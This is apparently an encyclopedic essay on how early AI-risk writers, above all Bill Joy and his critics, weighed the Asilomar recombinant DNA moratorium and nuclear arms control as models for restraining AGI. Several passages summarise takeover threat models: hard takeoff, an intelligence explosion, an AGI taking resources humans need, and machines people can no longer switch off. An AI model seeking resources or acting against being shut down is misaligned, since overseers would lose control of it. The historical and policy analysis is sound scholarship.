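# How early AI-risk writers read Asilomar and nuclear arms control as models for restraining AI

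## The two precedents and the writers who turned to them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that performs at or above human level across a wide range of tasks, including new ones. Between 2000 and about 2015, a small number of writers argued that such a system, if built, might kill very large numbers of people. Some of them asked whether anyone could hold back its development, and looked for guidance to two earlier attempts to restrain a dangerous technology. Biologists paused part of their own research on recombinant DNA in 1974 and 1975, and governments spent the decades after 1945 trying to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Most of the writers who made the comparison doubted that either case would apply to AI.

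### Recombinant DNA, 1971–1982

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. Much of the early work was done in the biochemistry department at Stanford University, where Paul Berg's laboratory studied SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours. In the summer of 1971 Berg's graduate student Janet Mertz told a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, in New York State, that she planned to put SV40 genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who ran the course, objected at once. Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that he contacted Berg and insisted the work stop, because it might copy a cancer-causing gene and spread it among people. Berg at first saw no real danger. In October 1971 his colleague David Jackson joined SV40 DNA to bacterial DNA in a test tube, by Yi's account the first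 such molecule from two unrelated species. That winter Berg suspended the work, and nobody in his laboratory put the molecule into a living cell.

Berg could make that decision only for his own laboratory, and the technique was getting easier. In 1972 Mertz and Ronald Davis found that a single enzyme cut DNA in a way that left "sticky" ends, which made it simple to join pieces from different sources. By March 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, had used the enzyme to build new plasmids (small rings of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own) with genes for antibiotic resistance, and had grown them in *E. coli*. Boyer announced the result that June at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a research meeting in New Hampshire, and the participants voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll,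 who chaired the meeting, warned in the letter that some hybrid molecules "may prove hazardous to laboratory workers and to the public" and asked for an expert panel. By October, Cohen, Boyer and another of Berg's students, John Morrow, had copied frog genes in bacteria, which showed that the method worked for animal DNA too.

The academy turned to Berg, whose panel met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974. The panel's letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), appeared in *Science* on 26 July. Its eleven signatories asked researchers throughout the world to join them in "voluntarily deferring" two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria new kinds of antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins they did not already make. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that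 cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The signatories asked only for careful thought before experiments that spliced ordinary animal DNA into bacterial plasmids. They also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research in the United States, to set up a committee to write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting early the next year. They acknowledged that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

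Historians call the result a moratorium, an agreed temporary halt to a kind of research, although the word does not appear in the letter. The halt covered only listed experiments and had no legal force. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed it.

The meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar Conference Center in Pacific Grove, California. Berg had organised an earlier one there, in January 1973, on the hazards of laboratory work with tumour viruses, but "Asilomar" without a date nearly always means the 1975 meeting. About 150 scientists, with some lawyers and journalists, spent four days debating whether to lift the moratorium and on what terms. They concluded, though not unanimously, that research should resume under containment, meaning physical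 and biological barriers that keep an experimental organism inside the laboratory, with stronger barriers for experiments that seemed riskier. The National Academy of Sciences' Assembly of Life Sciences approved the academy's *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) on 20 May.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had already set up its committee in October 1974, and on 23 June 1976 the NIH director issued the *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines*. At first they bound only researchers funded by NIH. Other federal agencies then adopted the same rules for the work they funded, and most companies chose to follow them, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for the US Congress. Members of Congress wanted to go further. Some proposed licences for laboratories, and one proposal would have stopped all the research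 until the risk had been assessed. Two major bills got through committee in 1977 and 1978, but neither reached the floor of its chamber.

NIH loosened the rules within a few years. It reissued them in December 1978 with a standing procedure for changing them. In January 1980 it lowered the containment requirements for many experiments with K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* used as the host in about 80 per cent of all studies, and in July 1981 it exempted research with K-12 from the guidelines. In April 1981 David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and Allen Campbell proposed making the guidelines a voluntary code with no punishments. The NIH committee instead voted 17 to 3 in February 1982 to keep them mandatory for institutions that took NIH funds. The committee then worked mainly on human gene therapy. In 1997, according to the timeline in the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight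 and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014), the Food and Drug Administration took over sole authority to approve trials, and the committee kept an advisory role.

### Nuclear weapons, 1945–1970

Time's *Doomsday*, a magazine account of the recombinant DNA affair, named 1939 as the last time scientists had tried to police themselves in this way. That year a handful of physicists asked their colleagues to stop publishing atomic data so that Germany could not use it. Their effort soon gave way to government secrecy and the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that tested the first atomic bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. In August the United States dropped two more on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964.

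Once the bomb existed, restraint became a matter for governments. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to a new United Nations commission on atomic energy, proposed an international authority to control dangerous atomic work everywhere. Once that control was in place, the United States would give up its bombs. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the Baruch Plan was never adopted.

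Governments did agree on something more modest. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an agency to spread the peaceful uses of atomic energy, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was established in 1957, with headquarters in Vienna. It helps countries use nuclear technology, and it also sends inspectors to check that they do not divert fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a bomb's chain reaction, into weapons. These two jobs are somewhat in tension. Arms controllers use the term "verification" for checking whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it.

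The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, or Non-Proliferation Treaty, gave the inspectors a much larger task. It opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970. It defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. These states promise not to help others get the bomb and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire the bomb and accept IAEA inspection, and in exchange they keep the right to civil nuclear technology. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty set no ceiling on the arsenals of the five nuclear-weapon states. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on their own missiles separately and reached their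 first agreements in 1972.

Both histories involve dual-use technology, which can serve peaceful or harmful ends. A reactor that makes electricity also makes plutonium. Recombinant bacteria can produce insulin, and in principle they could produce a weapon. In June 1982, the NIH committee considered adding a ban on using recombinant DNA for biological warfare. It decided against one because, as Johnson reports, its members thought the 1972 international convention against biological weapons already covered the case. In both fields the authorities tried to forbid the weapon while leaving most of the science alone, which requires a way to tell the two apart.

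### What the writers feared from AGI

AGI was a strange thing to worry about compared with these two technologies, since it did not exist and nobody knew how to make it. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of the proposals made up to then, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) contrast AGI with the "narrow" AI of the time, which might beat a person at chess but do nothing else. They trace the term "AGI" to Mark Gubrud, who also wrote about how automation might affect cooperation between states. They define a catastrophic risk as one that could cause ten million deaths or more. An existential risk threatens human extinction.

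They set out two routes to such an outcome. On the slower route, companies and governments hand more and more work to AGIs because the machines are cheaper and better at it, until people depend on them too heavily to replace them. On the faster route, AI capabilities jump suddenly. When someone finds the right software, there might already be enough computing power to run millions of copies at once, or AGIs might design faster and faster hardware for themselves. These writers were most concerned with a third possibility, an intelligence explosion, which the British statistician I. J. Good had described in 1965. On this hypothesis, an AGI designs a more intelligent AGI, which designs a better one still, and the pace of improvement rises so rapidly that human beings soon fall far behind.

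Neither route requires the machines to be malevolent. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that resources and continued existence are useful for almost any goal. An AGI indifferent to people might therefore take what they need to live. The argument is abstract, and Sotala and Yampolskiy report that several people rejected it or its premises. The economist Robin Hanson, for example, accepted that AGI might make the economy double in months but expected something more like another Industrial Revolution than a disaster.

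How useful the precedents are depends partly on how fast AI would advance. Berg and his colleagues had time to hold a conference after the first alarming experiments, and diplomats had time to negotiate a treaty after the first bombs. Sotala and Yampolskiy define a "hard takeoff" as one in which an AGI gains effective control of the world within a few years or less, a limit they chose because even a few years might be too short for society to react. If society could not react in time, restraints would have to be in place before anyone built the dangerous system. In a slow takeoff, rules made after the first alarm might still work.

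### Who the writers were

The idea of giving up intelligent machines is older than computers. In 1863 the English novelist Samuel Butler wrote that "war to the death should be instantly proclaimed" on machines in general. The modern discussion starts with Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, who published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired* in April 2000. Joy was responding to Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had predicted that machines would overtake human intelligence within decades and who mostly looked forward to it. Joy took the prediction seriously but was alarmed by it. He proposed "relinquishment" of robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, by which he meant giving up both their development and the pursuit of the knowledge behind them, because he considered them too dangerous.

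Kurzweil and the philosopher Max More both answered him, Kurzweil at greatest length in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). More had founded the Extropy Institute, a group devoted to using technology to overcome human limits, and he was defending that goal against what he saw as a call to abandon it.

Other writers came to AI risk through a general interest in disasters. Bostrom, who later directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, published a paper on existential risks in 2002, when hardly any academic work treated human extinction as a single topic. Richard Posner, a US federal appeals judge, wrote *Catastrophe* (2004) because he thought that law and policy dealt badly with unlikely but enormous disasters. He listed AI after asteroids, pandemics and other risks, and thought that dedicated work on it could wait. But he wanted a federal board with the power to forbid research that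 posed an undue risk to human survival.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had no university post, focused entirely on AI. In 2000 he helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and he wrote the chapter on AI in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. He was answering people who assumed that an intelligent machine would be friendly by default, or that there would be time to correct it. Carl Shulman, who worked with the same institute, considered what would follow if Yudkowsky was right. In a 2009 paper on arms control, he examined what states would do once they believed in an intelligence explosion. Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician at Bostrom's institute, worked with Bostrom and Shulman on a model of a race between AI developers.

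Ben Goertzel was trying to build AGI himself, and he wrote partly in reply to people who thought he should be stopped or slowed. In 2012 he and Joel Pitt argued for open development instead of regulation, though that same year he also discussed whether humanity should build a limited AI "nanny" to delay more advanced systems. James Miller, an economist at Smith College, used game theory in *Singularity Rising* (2012) to ask what companies and armies would do if they expected AGI to be dangerous and enormously valuable.

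The last works in the group look back over the others. Kaj Sotala, then at MIRI, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist then at the University of Louisville, compiled a survey. Katja Grace, also at MIRI, wrote the one long study of the biological precedent, *The Asilomar Conference* (2015). She took her questions from a conversation with Alexander Berger of GiveWell, which evaluates charities. Berger had listed reasons why preparing for AI looked unpromising to him, including that the danger was unlike earlier ones, that few eminent scientists were worried, and that people were proposing to act fifteen years or more ahead with little feedback on whether they were helping. Grace wanted to know whether the biologists of the 1970s had faced the same difficulties.

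This literature was small, and most people who worked on AI paid it little attention. Sotala and Yampolskiy cited more than 300 works in their survey, published in the physics journal *Physica Scripta*, but many of these came from neighbouring subjects, and a good share of those on AI risk itself had appeared on personal websites, blogs or MIRI's own pages. They wrote that mainstream academic opinion did not consider AGI a serious threat. They cited a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence that found overall scepticism about the danger but favoured more research, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called worry about AGI an "imprudent pastime" because it drew attention away from more pressing threats. Grace observed that AI researchers rarely led action on AI risk, whereas leading molecular biologists had signed the 1974 letter.

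Many of the writers also had ties to one another. Bostrom, Shulman and Armstrong were co-authors, and Yudkowsky, Shulman, Sotala and Grace all had ties to one institute in Berkeley. When several of them agree that a precedent fails, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were unconnected. Joy, Posner, Miller and Goertzel came from elsewhere, which is partly why their views are useful.

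By early 2015 the comparison had begun to reach a wider public, sometimes as a reason to doubt fears about AI rather than to support restraint. Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates had voiced alarm about AI, and in Nautilus' *Will Humans Be Able to Control Computers That Are Smarter Than Us?* (2015), Brian Gallagher asked whether their fear might be like the fear of recombinant DNA, whose most pessimistic critics had turned out to be wrong.

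Together, these writers suggest five conditions that restraint seems to need, though none of them proposed all five. First, people have to be able to see the hazard. Goertzel and Pitt thought that regulation might have to wait for an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that made the prospect of AGI obvious to the public and policy makers. Second, the experts have to be able and willing to restrain themselves. Sotala and Yampolskiy warned that rules might fail if developers privately thought the fears overblown. Third, the work has to depend on materials that somebody can count and control. Miller pointed out that a nuclear weapon takes substantial infrastructure and that AGI would take much less. Fourth, inspectors have to be able to catch cheats, and cheats have to face penalties, which is why Shulman considered whether machines might one day serve as trusted inspectors. Fifth, the incentive to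 defect has to be weak enough to resist. Miller feared that it would not be, since each developer could reason that if he did not take the risk, somebody else would take it first.

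## Bill Joy's case for relinquishment in 2000

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) had already raised several of these difficulties but still argued for restraint. He dates his alarm to the autumn of 1998, when he and Kurzweil spoke at the same technology conference and talked in the hotel bar. Kurzweil said people were going to become robots or fuse with them. Joy had thought of sentient robots as science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil's record as an inventor. When he read part of Kurzweil's forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he felt sure Kurzweil was understating the dangers.

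The essay went on sale in *Wired* on 13 March 2000. Markoff (2000), who reported on it in The New York Times that day, found it striking because people in the computer industry almost always expected new technology to do more good than harm. Joy had been one of them. According to Salon (2000), his last big appearance in the press had been in 1998, promoting Sun's new networking software.

### From self-replication to relinquishment

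Joy's argument starts with computing power. He had helped design three microprocessor architectures, and until 1999 he thought chips might reach physical limits around 2010. Then the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, in which single molecules serve as circuit elements, had become practical. Joy concluded that computers could keep improving at the same rate for another thirty years. By 2030 manufacturers might build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which he thought would be enough for Kurzweil's robots. Genetic engineering would advance too, as would nanotechnology, the manipulation of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules.

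Joy thought self-replication set these three fields apart from earlier dangerous technologies. A bomb explodes only once, but a germ or machine that copies itself can keep spreading after the person who released it has lost control of it. Joy knew a mild form of the problem from 25 years of work on computer networks, where runaway copying can at worst take down a machine or a network. He expected much worse in the physical world. Somebody might release an engineered plague, by accident or on purpose. Eric Drexler, whose book *Engines of Creation* had introduced Joy to nanotechnology, had warned that artificial "bacteria" might spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. Joy also thought that once an intelligent robot existed, it was only a small step to a robot that made evolved copies of itself, and so to a robot species.

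Joy then considered who could do such things. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons had tended to need large plants. In *Technology and Humanity Reach Crossroads*, the short talk of October 1999 that he expanded into the essay, he called these requirements "the great advantage we had" and gave uranium processing as his example. But individuals or small groups could use the new technologies with knowledge alone, and Joy coined the phrase "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" for the result.

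Walker's *An Interview with Bill Joy*, published the same year, gives the reasoning behind this forecast. Joy argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics were all turning into work done on computers, which would lower the barrier to entry and eventually remove it. He conceded that geneticists still needed laboratory experiments. Someone who thinks laboratory work will always be the hard part has little reason to accept this part of his argument.

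Governments had developed the weapons of the twentieth century mostly in their own laboratories, but companies were developing the new technologies for profit, so a government could not end this research by closing a weapons programme. Joy also thought that nobody stood to gain by publicising the dangers. He told Walker that he worried less about a megalomaniac out of a James Bond film than about a normal business venture that ended in unforeseen disaster. This seems at odds with his essay, which warns of the power that new technology would give to "extreme individuals". Keeping dangerous knowledge from a murderer is a different problem from making a careless company slow down, but Joy often wrote as if one remedy would solve both.

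Joy rejected two alternatives before settling on relinquishment. The first was colonising space, but he asked who would be responsible for those left behind, and he suspected that the colonists would take their problems with them. The second was building shields against the new technologies. Joy recalled the Reagan administration's planned defence against Soviet missiles, which the physicist Luis Alvarez had dismissed as the work of "very bright guys with no common sense". Drexler wanted a nanotechnological immune system for the whole biosphere, and Joy replied that it might malfunction and attack the biosphere. For genetics and robotics, he simply asserted that shields would come too late and that their side effects would be at least as dangerous as the threat. He gave Walker a better reason: a defence has to stop every virus, including those nobody has seen yet, while an attacker needs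 only one.

I'd-be-safe reasoning of this kind matters a great deal to the conclusion, because relinquishment is the "only realistic alternative" only if defence is hopeless.

Joy argued for relinquishment in detail only in the case of nanotechnology, and he later put money into defences. Huang (2006), in *How much do we need to know?*, reports that Joy's venture-capital firm had raised $200 million for biodefence and pandemic preparedness, including antiviral drugs and faster vaccines.

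By relinquishment Joy meant limits on whatever was too dangerous in the three fields, not a ban on all of them. He thought that golden rice, a crop engineered to contain vitamin A, was probably a good thing if its developers took proper care. He also planned to keep making software more reliable, and said he would be obliged to stop only if he came to believe that this made the world more dangerous. He never specified where the limits should fall, but wrote that people would first have to agree on what they wanted as a species, and then they might understand what to give up.

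### The bomb as a warning

Joy took most of his history from the atomic bomb, and he used it mainly to show how restraint fails. J. Robert Oppenheimer and his colleagues at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, had feared that Hitler would get one first. After Germany surrendered in May 1945, some of the physicists suggested that the work should perhaps stop, but Oppenheimer argued for continuing so that the United Nations would know about atomic weapons from its beginning. Joy found this reason strange and thought the project's momentum was a more likely explanation, since the first test was only weeks away. The physicists also went ahead despite Edward Teller's early calculation that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. A revised calculation put the chance at three in a million.

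The example supports Joy's argument less clearly than he would like, because the war with Japan continued until August, and he acknowledges how strongly President Truman wanted to end it. But his point about momentum can stand even if the physicists had other reasons to continue, since they found those reasons when their original one disappeared.

After the war, Oppenheimer helped write the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which recommended that states hand over dangerous atomic work to an international agency. Joy calls this a form of relinquishment, and it is the closest nuclear parallel to what he wanted. The report led to the Baruch Plan, and Joy writes that when the plan failed, the opportunity to avoid an arms race "was lost, and very quickly". But that opportunity may never have existed. Joy quotes the historian Richard Rhodes, who blamed Baruch for burdening the plan with sanctions but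 also thought Stalin would almost certainly have rejected it anyway.

Joy thought the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists had met since 1957 to discuss arms control, had started "roughly 15 years too late". Starting 15 years earlier would have put the first meeting around 1942, before anyone had built an atomic bomb. He wanted the equivalent discussion of robotics, genetics and nanotechnology to begin before the dangerous inventions existed, and he proposed that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences take it up alongside its work with Pugwash.

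Joy thought the people of 1945 had faced a simpler problem. Military and commercial nuclear work were reasonably easy to separate, bomb tests were hard to hide, and instruments could detect the radioactivity. Governments could keep weapons research inside national laboratories. Joy took little comfort from the absence of a war or an implacable enemy in 2000, because he thought habit, desire and economic competition were driving people forward instead. He told Markoff he doubted that anyone could restrain these advances in the commercial world.

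Joy himself raised the objection that later writers would make to the nuclear comparison. A nuclear weapons project needs uranium or plutonium, scarce materials that others can monitor or withhold. Ideas, he wrote, "don't need to be mined and refined", and anyone can copy them. He took this as a reason to hurry, because if nobody can take back an idea once it is out, the only time to act is before people have it.

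His account of robotics does not entirely fit this, because he had based his prediction of when intelligent robots would arrive on the progress of computer hardware, which is made in factories. Manuela Veloso, who built robots at Carnegie Mellon University, made a similar point to him at a forum in San Francisco in February 2001. Scheinin (2001), in *Guiding Science*, reports that she told him, "You shut Sun and I will close my laboratory," arguing that robotics could not advance without very fast computers, which Joy's company made.

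### Biological weapons as the model

Joy's one encouraging precedent, his "shining example", was the American decision to give up biological weapons. President Nixon announced it in 1969. The physicist Freeman Dyson, writing in The New York Review of Books in February 2003, traced the decision to the biologist Matthew Meselson, a neighbour and friend of Henry Kissinger. Meselson persuaded Kissinger, by then Nixon's national security adviser, that the programme endangered the United States more than any enemy, and Kissinger persuaded Nixon. The United States destroyed its stockpile without waiting for other countries, and the decision needed no vote in the Senate. Britain soon followed. The Biological Weapons Convention came in 1972. Joy treats it and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 as putting the same relinquishment into law.

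The reasoning behind the decision appealed to Joy because it took account of copying. These weapons would take enormous effort to create, but others could then duplicate them easily, and they might reach hostile states or terrorists. A country that led the research would therefore be creating threats to itself. If the same holds for engineered organisms or robots, the leader in the field has a selfish reason to stop, even if its rivals continue. Joy hoped that governments would next abolish nuclear weapons and so get into the habit of giving up dangerous technologies. He admitted that this would be hard, since the US Senate had just rejected a treaty banning nuclear tests. As an easier step, he suggested keeping only 100 nuclear weapons worldwide, which he thought would remove the threat of extinction.

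An early response in the Los Angeles Times, *Tech Patriarch Sees Need to Keep Robotic, Genetic Genies in Bottle*, called the 1972 convention "a thin reed on which to hang his argument", because several countries had ignored it and the defensive research it allowed was almost identical to offensive research. Meselson later wrote that the Soviet Union even expanded its programme after the convention had made it illegal.

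Joy was praising a decision that the United States took without conditions, so the Soviet breach does limited damage to his example. A larger problem is that the Americans gave up little. According to Dyson, most biologists had nothing to do with weapons, and most of the few who did opposed them. He also found it hard to imagine circumstances in which the United States would have wanted to use biological weapons. Nixon ended a government programme that had few supporters, and microbiology research continued. Joy was asking companies to forgo products that he expected to be enormously lucrative, and asking scientists to leave some questions alone. The renunciation of 1969 is good evidence that a state will sometimes drop a weapon unilaterally, but much weaker evidence that an industry would drop a line of research.

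### How anyone would know that the work had stopped

Joy called verification a difficult but solvable problem. He said the difficulty of verifying an agreement is "directly proportional" to the difficulty of telling forbidden activities from legitimate ones, though he had no measurements to support an exact proportion. An inspector looking for nuclear tests in 1960 could rely on radioactivity, because no permitted activity would look quite like a nuclear explosion. But if a treaty forbids making a virus more contagious and allows work on vaccines, an inspector may find the same equipment and many of the same experiments whether or not a laboratory is complying. To detect a violation, the inspector has to know what the researchers are trying to do, which means seeing their notes, data and plans.

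Joy put great weight on transparency. He wanted a verification regime like the one for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale, with inspectors working in cyberspace as well as at physical sites. Companies would have to let inspectors see work they regarded as trade secrets. He expected them to resist, and suggested that new intellectual property protections might make inspection acceptable, but he did not describe any. He also expected citizens to object, because the system would reduce their privacy and freedom of action. The biological model was itself weak, and Dyson, who defended the 1972 convention, conceded that compliance might be impossible to verify.

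Joy's other safeguard was the conscience of the people doing the work. He wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct resembling doctors' Hippocratic oath, and to report violations even at high personal risk. He was answering a call from Hans Bethe, a senior surviving member of the Manhattan Project, for all scientists to stop working on weapons of mass destruction. The oath suits Joy's rule because an insider usually knows what a project is for and an inspector may not. But it would work best on people who already shared his fears. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Do no harm,' scientists are told* pointed out that a London group, the Institute for Social Invention, had already proposed an oath of this kind.

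Over the next few years, Joy added to the list and changed its emphasis. In a Washington Post article that Dyson quotes, he called for an international body to examine new technologies in public and for stricter liability, enforced through insurance. He also distinguished dangerous knowledge that should come under international control from knowledge that nobody should pursue at all. According to Castillo's *Chief Sun Scientist Worries About Technology's Effects*, he said at Harvard in May 2000 that Americans might have to amend the Constitution to distinguish speech from computer code that worked as a weapon. In San Francisco the following February, he proposed limits on free speech.

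By 2006 Joy was recommending insurance as a substitute for regulation. Actuaries would estimate the chance of a catastrophe, companies would pay accordingly, and the most dangerous products would become too expensive to sell. He told Huang that this meant "less regulation and more accountability". The proposal differed greatly from relinquishment, although he still wanted scientists to stop publishing the genetic sequences of pathogens.

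### Whether Joy appealed to Asilomar

Neither Asilomar nor the 1974 moratorium appears in Joy's essay or its fifteen notes, although the biologists had stopped promising work before it hurt anyone, which is close to what he was asking of others. He did not mention them in his 1999 talk to the American Academy, or in his interviews with Walker in 2000 and Huang in 2006. Castillo and Scheinin, who reported his talks at Harvard and in San Francisco, do not record him raising them either. Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, names Pugwash as Joy's model for dealing with these issues. Dixon also says that Joy was producing at least one follow-up article or talk a week, so he may well have brought up Asilomar in one of them, but it was not a main part of his case.

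Some of what Joy said is hard to reconcile with Asilomar. He told Walker that scientists had historically rejected constraints because they believed pure science was good in itself, and that society lacked the institutions to decide where technology should go. The 1974 moratorium is an obvious exception to the first claim, and the NIH committee is at least a partial exception to the second. Joy perhaps came closest to the biologists' approach in a proposal he made after leaving Sun. Heron, in *Bill Joy in NYT*, summarises a magazine profile in which Joy suggested that "science guilds" should have the authority to limit access to dangerous ideas. Berg's panel was also a group of specialists trying to govern their own field, but it published its concerns and asked for an open meeting, whereas Joy's guilds would keep secrets.

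Dyson introduced the moratorium into the argument and used it against Joy. They debated at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2001, where Joy argued for extreme precaution and Dyson, on request, took the opposite extreme to make the debate interesting. In The New York Review of Books, Dyson complained that Joy "ignores the long history of effective action" by biologists to control dangerous technologies. He called their handling of recombinant DNA a "shining example" of responsible citizenship, using the same words Joy had used for biological disarmament. Dyson simplified the events when he described biologists as halting all gene-splicing experiments, since the 1974 letter asked them to defer only two types. He thought the episode showed that scientists could protect the public without the censorship he saw in Joy's proposals.

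Others were thinking about Asilomar at the same time because of the conference's 25th anniversary in February 2000. Marcia Barinaga's article "Asilomar Revisited: Lessons for Today?" appeared in *Science* in March, the month Joy's essay went on sale. *Reconsidering Asilomar*, in The Scientist, also marked the anniversary and remarked that regulating biotechnology had not become any easier. In July 2009, Lewis told a workshop on nanotechnology that scientists should consider an Asilomar-like conference once self-replicating machines were imminent, applying the biologists' method to one of Joy's three fields. Joy's essay and the Asilomar precedent therefore belong to the same discussion, but Asilomar should not be described as the model for the essay.

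### How much of the worry was about AI

The Globe and Mail's *Technology close to being out of control, respected Silicon Valley figure writes* (2000) opened with "supersmart machines" driving mankind to extinction. Joy's alarm did begin there, but robots were only one of his three subjects, and he had several separate fears about them. One came from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and whose manifesto Kurzweil had quoted. Kaczynski argued that people would let machines make more and more decisions, because machines would make better ones, until society was too complex to run without them and switching them off would amount to suicide. Joy considered the murders criminally insane but saw some merit in this reasoning. Kaczynski's scenario closely resembles the slower of the two routes to catastrophe that Sotala and Yampolskiy later described.

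Joy took another fear from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robots to outcompete humans for matter and energy much as North American mammals had displaced South American marsupials. Joy also doubted that people who downloaded their minds into machines would still be human. After a career spent struggling to make software reliable, he thought engineers were probably overestimating their ability to design something as ambitious as an artificial mind. He did not describe an intelligence explosion, although he came close with his robot species that makes evolved copies of itself.

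These fears fit his general argument less well than the fear of an engineered plague. The danger of "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" is that an individual will use easily copied knowledge to kill. In the passages from Kaczynski and Moravec, machines take over through ordinary commerce and convenience, and nobody needs to intend harm. An oath against building weapons would not obviously apply to an engineer making a useful robot, and an inspector would find nothing hidden.

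At Harvard, Joy named genetically engineered pathogens as the most immediate threat and ranked intelligent robots lower. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Innovation in the Biosciences* reports that participants in the Academy's 2000 and 2001 meetings discussed nanotechnology and robotics as well as genetics, but that the working group that took up Joy's concerns, led by Carl Kaysen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, concentrated on biotechnology.

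In his 2006 interview with Huang, Joy talked about pandemics and did not list intelligent machines among the dangers. He did not believe humanity would go extinct in the 21st century, though he thought people "could make a pretty big mess". He was confident computer chips would improve by another factor of 100, and he hoped cheap computers would bring better education, which he called "a great force for peace".

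## The replies to Joy

Joy's critics made three main arguments: nobody could enforce relinquishment, it would do more harm than good, and it should cover much less than whole fields of research. Most used more than one, and few dismissed the danger altogether. Kurzweil (2000) wrote in *Promise and Peril* that he often ended up defending Joy's scenarios when other people called them impossible.

### Whether anyone could enforce relinquishment

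Max More replied within two months, in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He challenged Joy's hope that people "could agree, as a species" on what to give up, because he thought six billion people would never agree to do without technologies that promised enormous benefits and had military uses. He pointed out that nuclear weapons had spread even though they were terrifying and relatively easy to detect. If governments could not prevent that, he asked, how could anybody stop every company, government and hidden group in the world from working on genetics, nanotechnology and robotics?

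More was counting any spread as a failure. But only a handful of states had the bomb in 2000, three decades after the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force, and a defender of the treaty could cite the same history as evidence that controls work fairly well. Whether that is good enough depends on how much damage a single violation would do. The world got through the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998, but it might not get through one release of a germ or machine that copies itself, so even a ban that held almost everywhere could end in disaster. More could have strengthened his case by saying so, but the argument would also have weakened his own plan, because a single failure of the defences he wanted to rely on could be just as disastrous.

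In Wired (2000), Joy had already noted that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* moved its Doomsday Clock closer to midnight in 1998, after India and Pakistan joined the nuclear powers. He saw the spread of the bomb as a sign of growing danger, whereas More saw it as a sign that bans were futile.

Kurzweil had other reasons for thinking a ban would fail. A general trend towards smaller components was leading to nanotechnology, and many groups were working on it for different purposes, so nobody could shut it down as one project. He also quoted a long passage arguing that technology is a single system whose bad parts nobody can remove, since medicine, for example, needs progress in chemistry, physics and computing. He then revealed that Kaczynski had written it. He had used the same delayed reveal in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Kurzweil agreed with Kaczynski that the benefits and risks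 were intertwined, but he judged the balance between them very differently.

He also thought that giving up technological advance would be "economic suicide" for people, companies and nations. If governments closed down broad areas of research, the work would continue underground, and terrorists or other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on the expertise. These two objections are partly in tension, because commercial pressure acts on companies with investors and customers, which governments can find and regulate. A secret laboratory has no such income, and after a ban it would also lose the suppliers, published results and trained staff that a legal industry provides. A ban might therefore slow underground work considerably. Joy could not easily make this argument, because he had claimed that small groups would soon need little besides knowledge.

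More feared that partial relinquishment would be worse than none. If responsible people stopped and others did not, the result would be "unilateral disarmament", and he hoped Joy would not become the Neville Chamberlain of 21st-century technology. Joy had already answered this with his main example, that the United States had renounced biological weapons regardless of what other countries did. More did not discuss biological weapons. He could have objected that the Americans had little use for them, whereas he expected the new technologies to supply the defences as well as the threats. More believed open societies could protect themselves only by having the most advanced knowledge, but he did not answer Joy's reasons for thinking that defences would fail.

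### Whether relinquishment would be right

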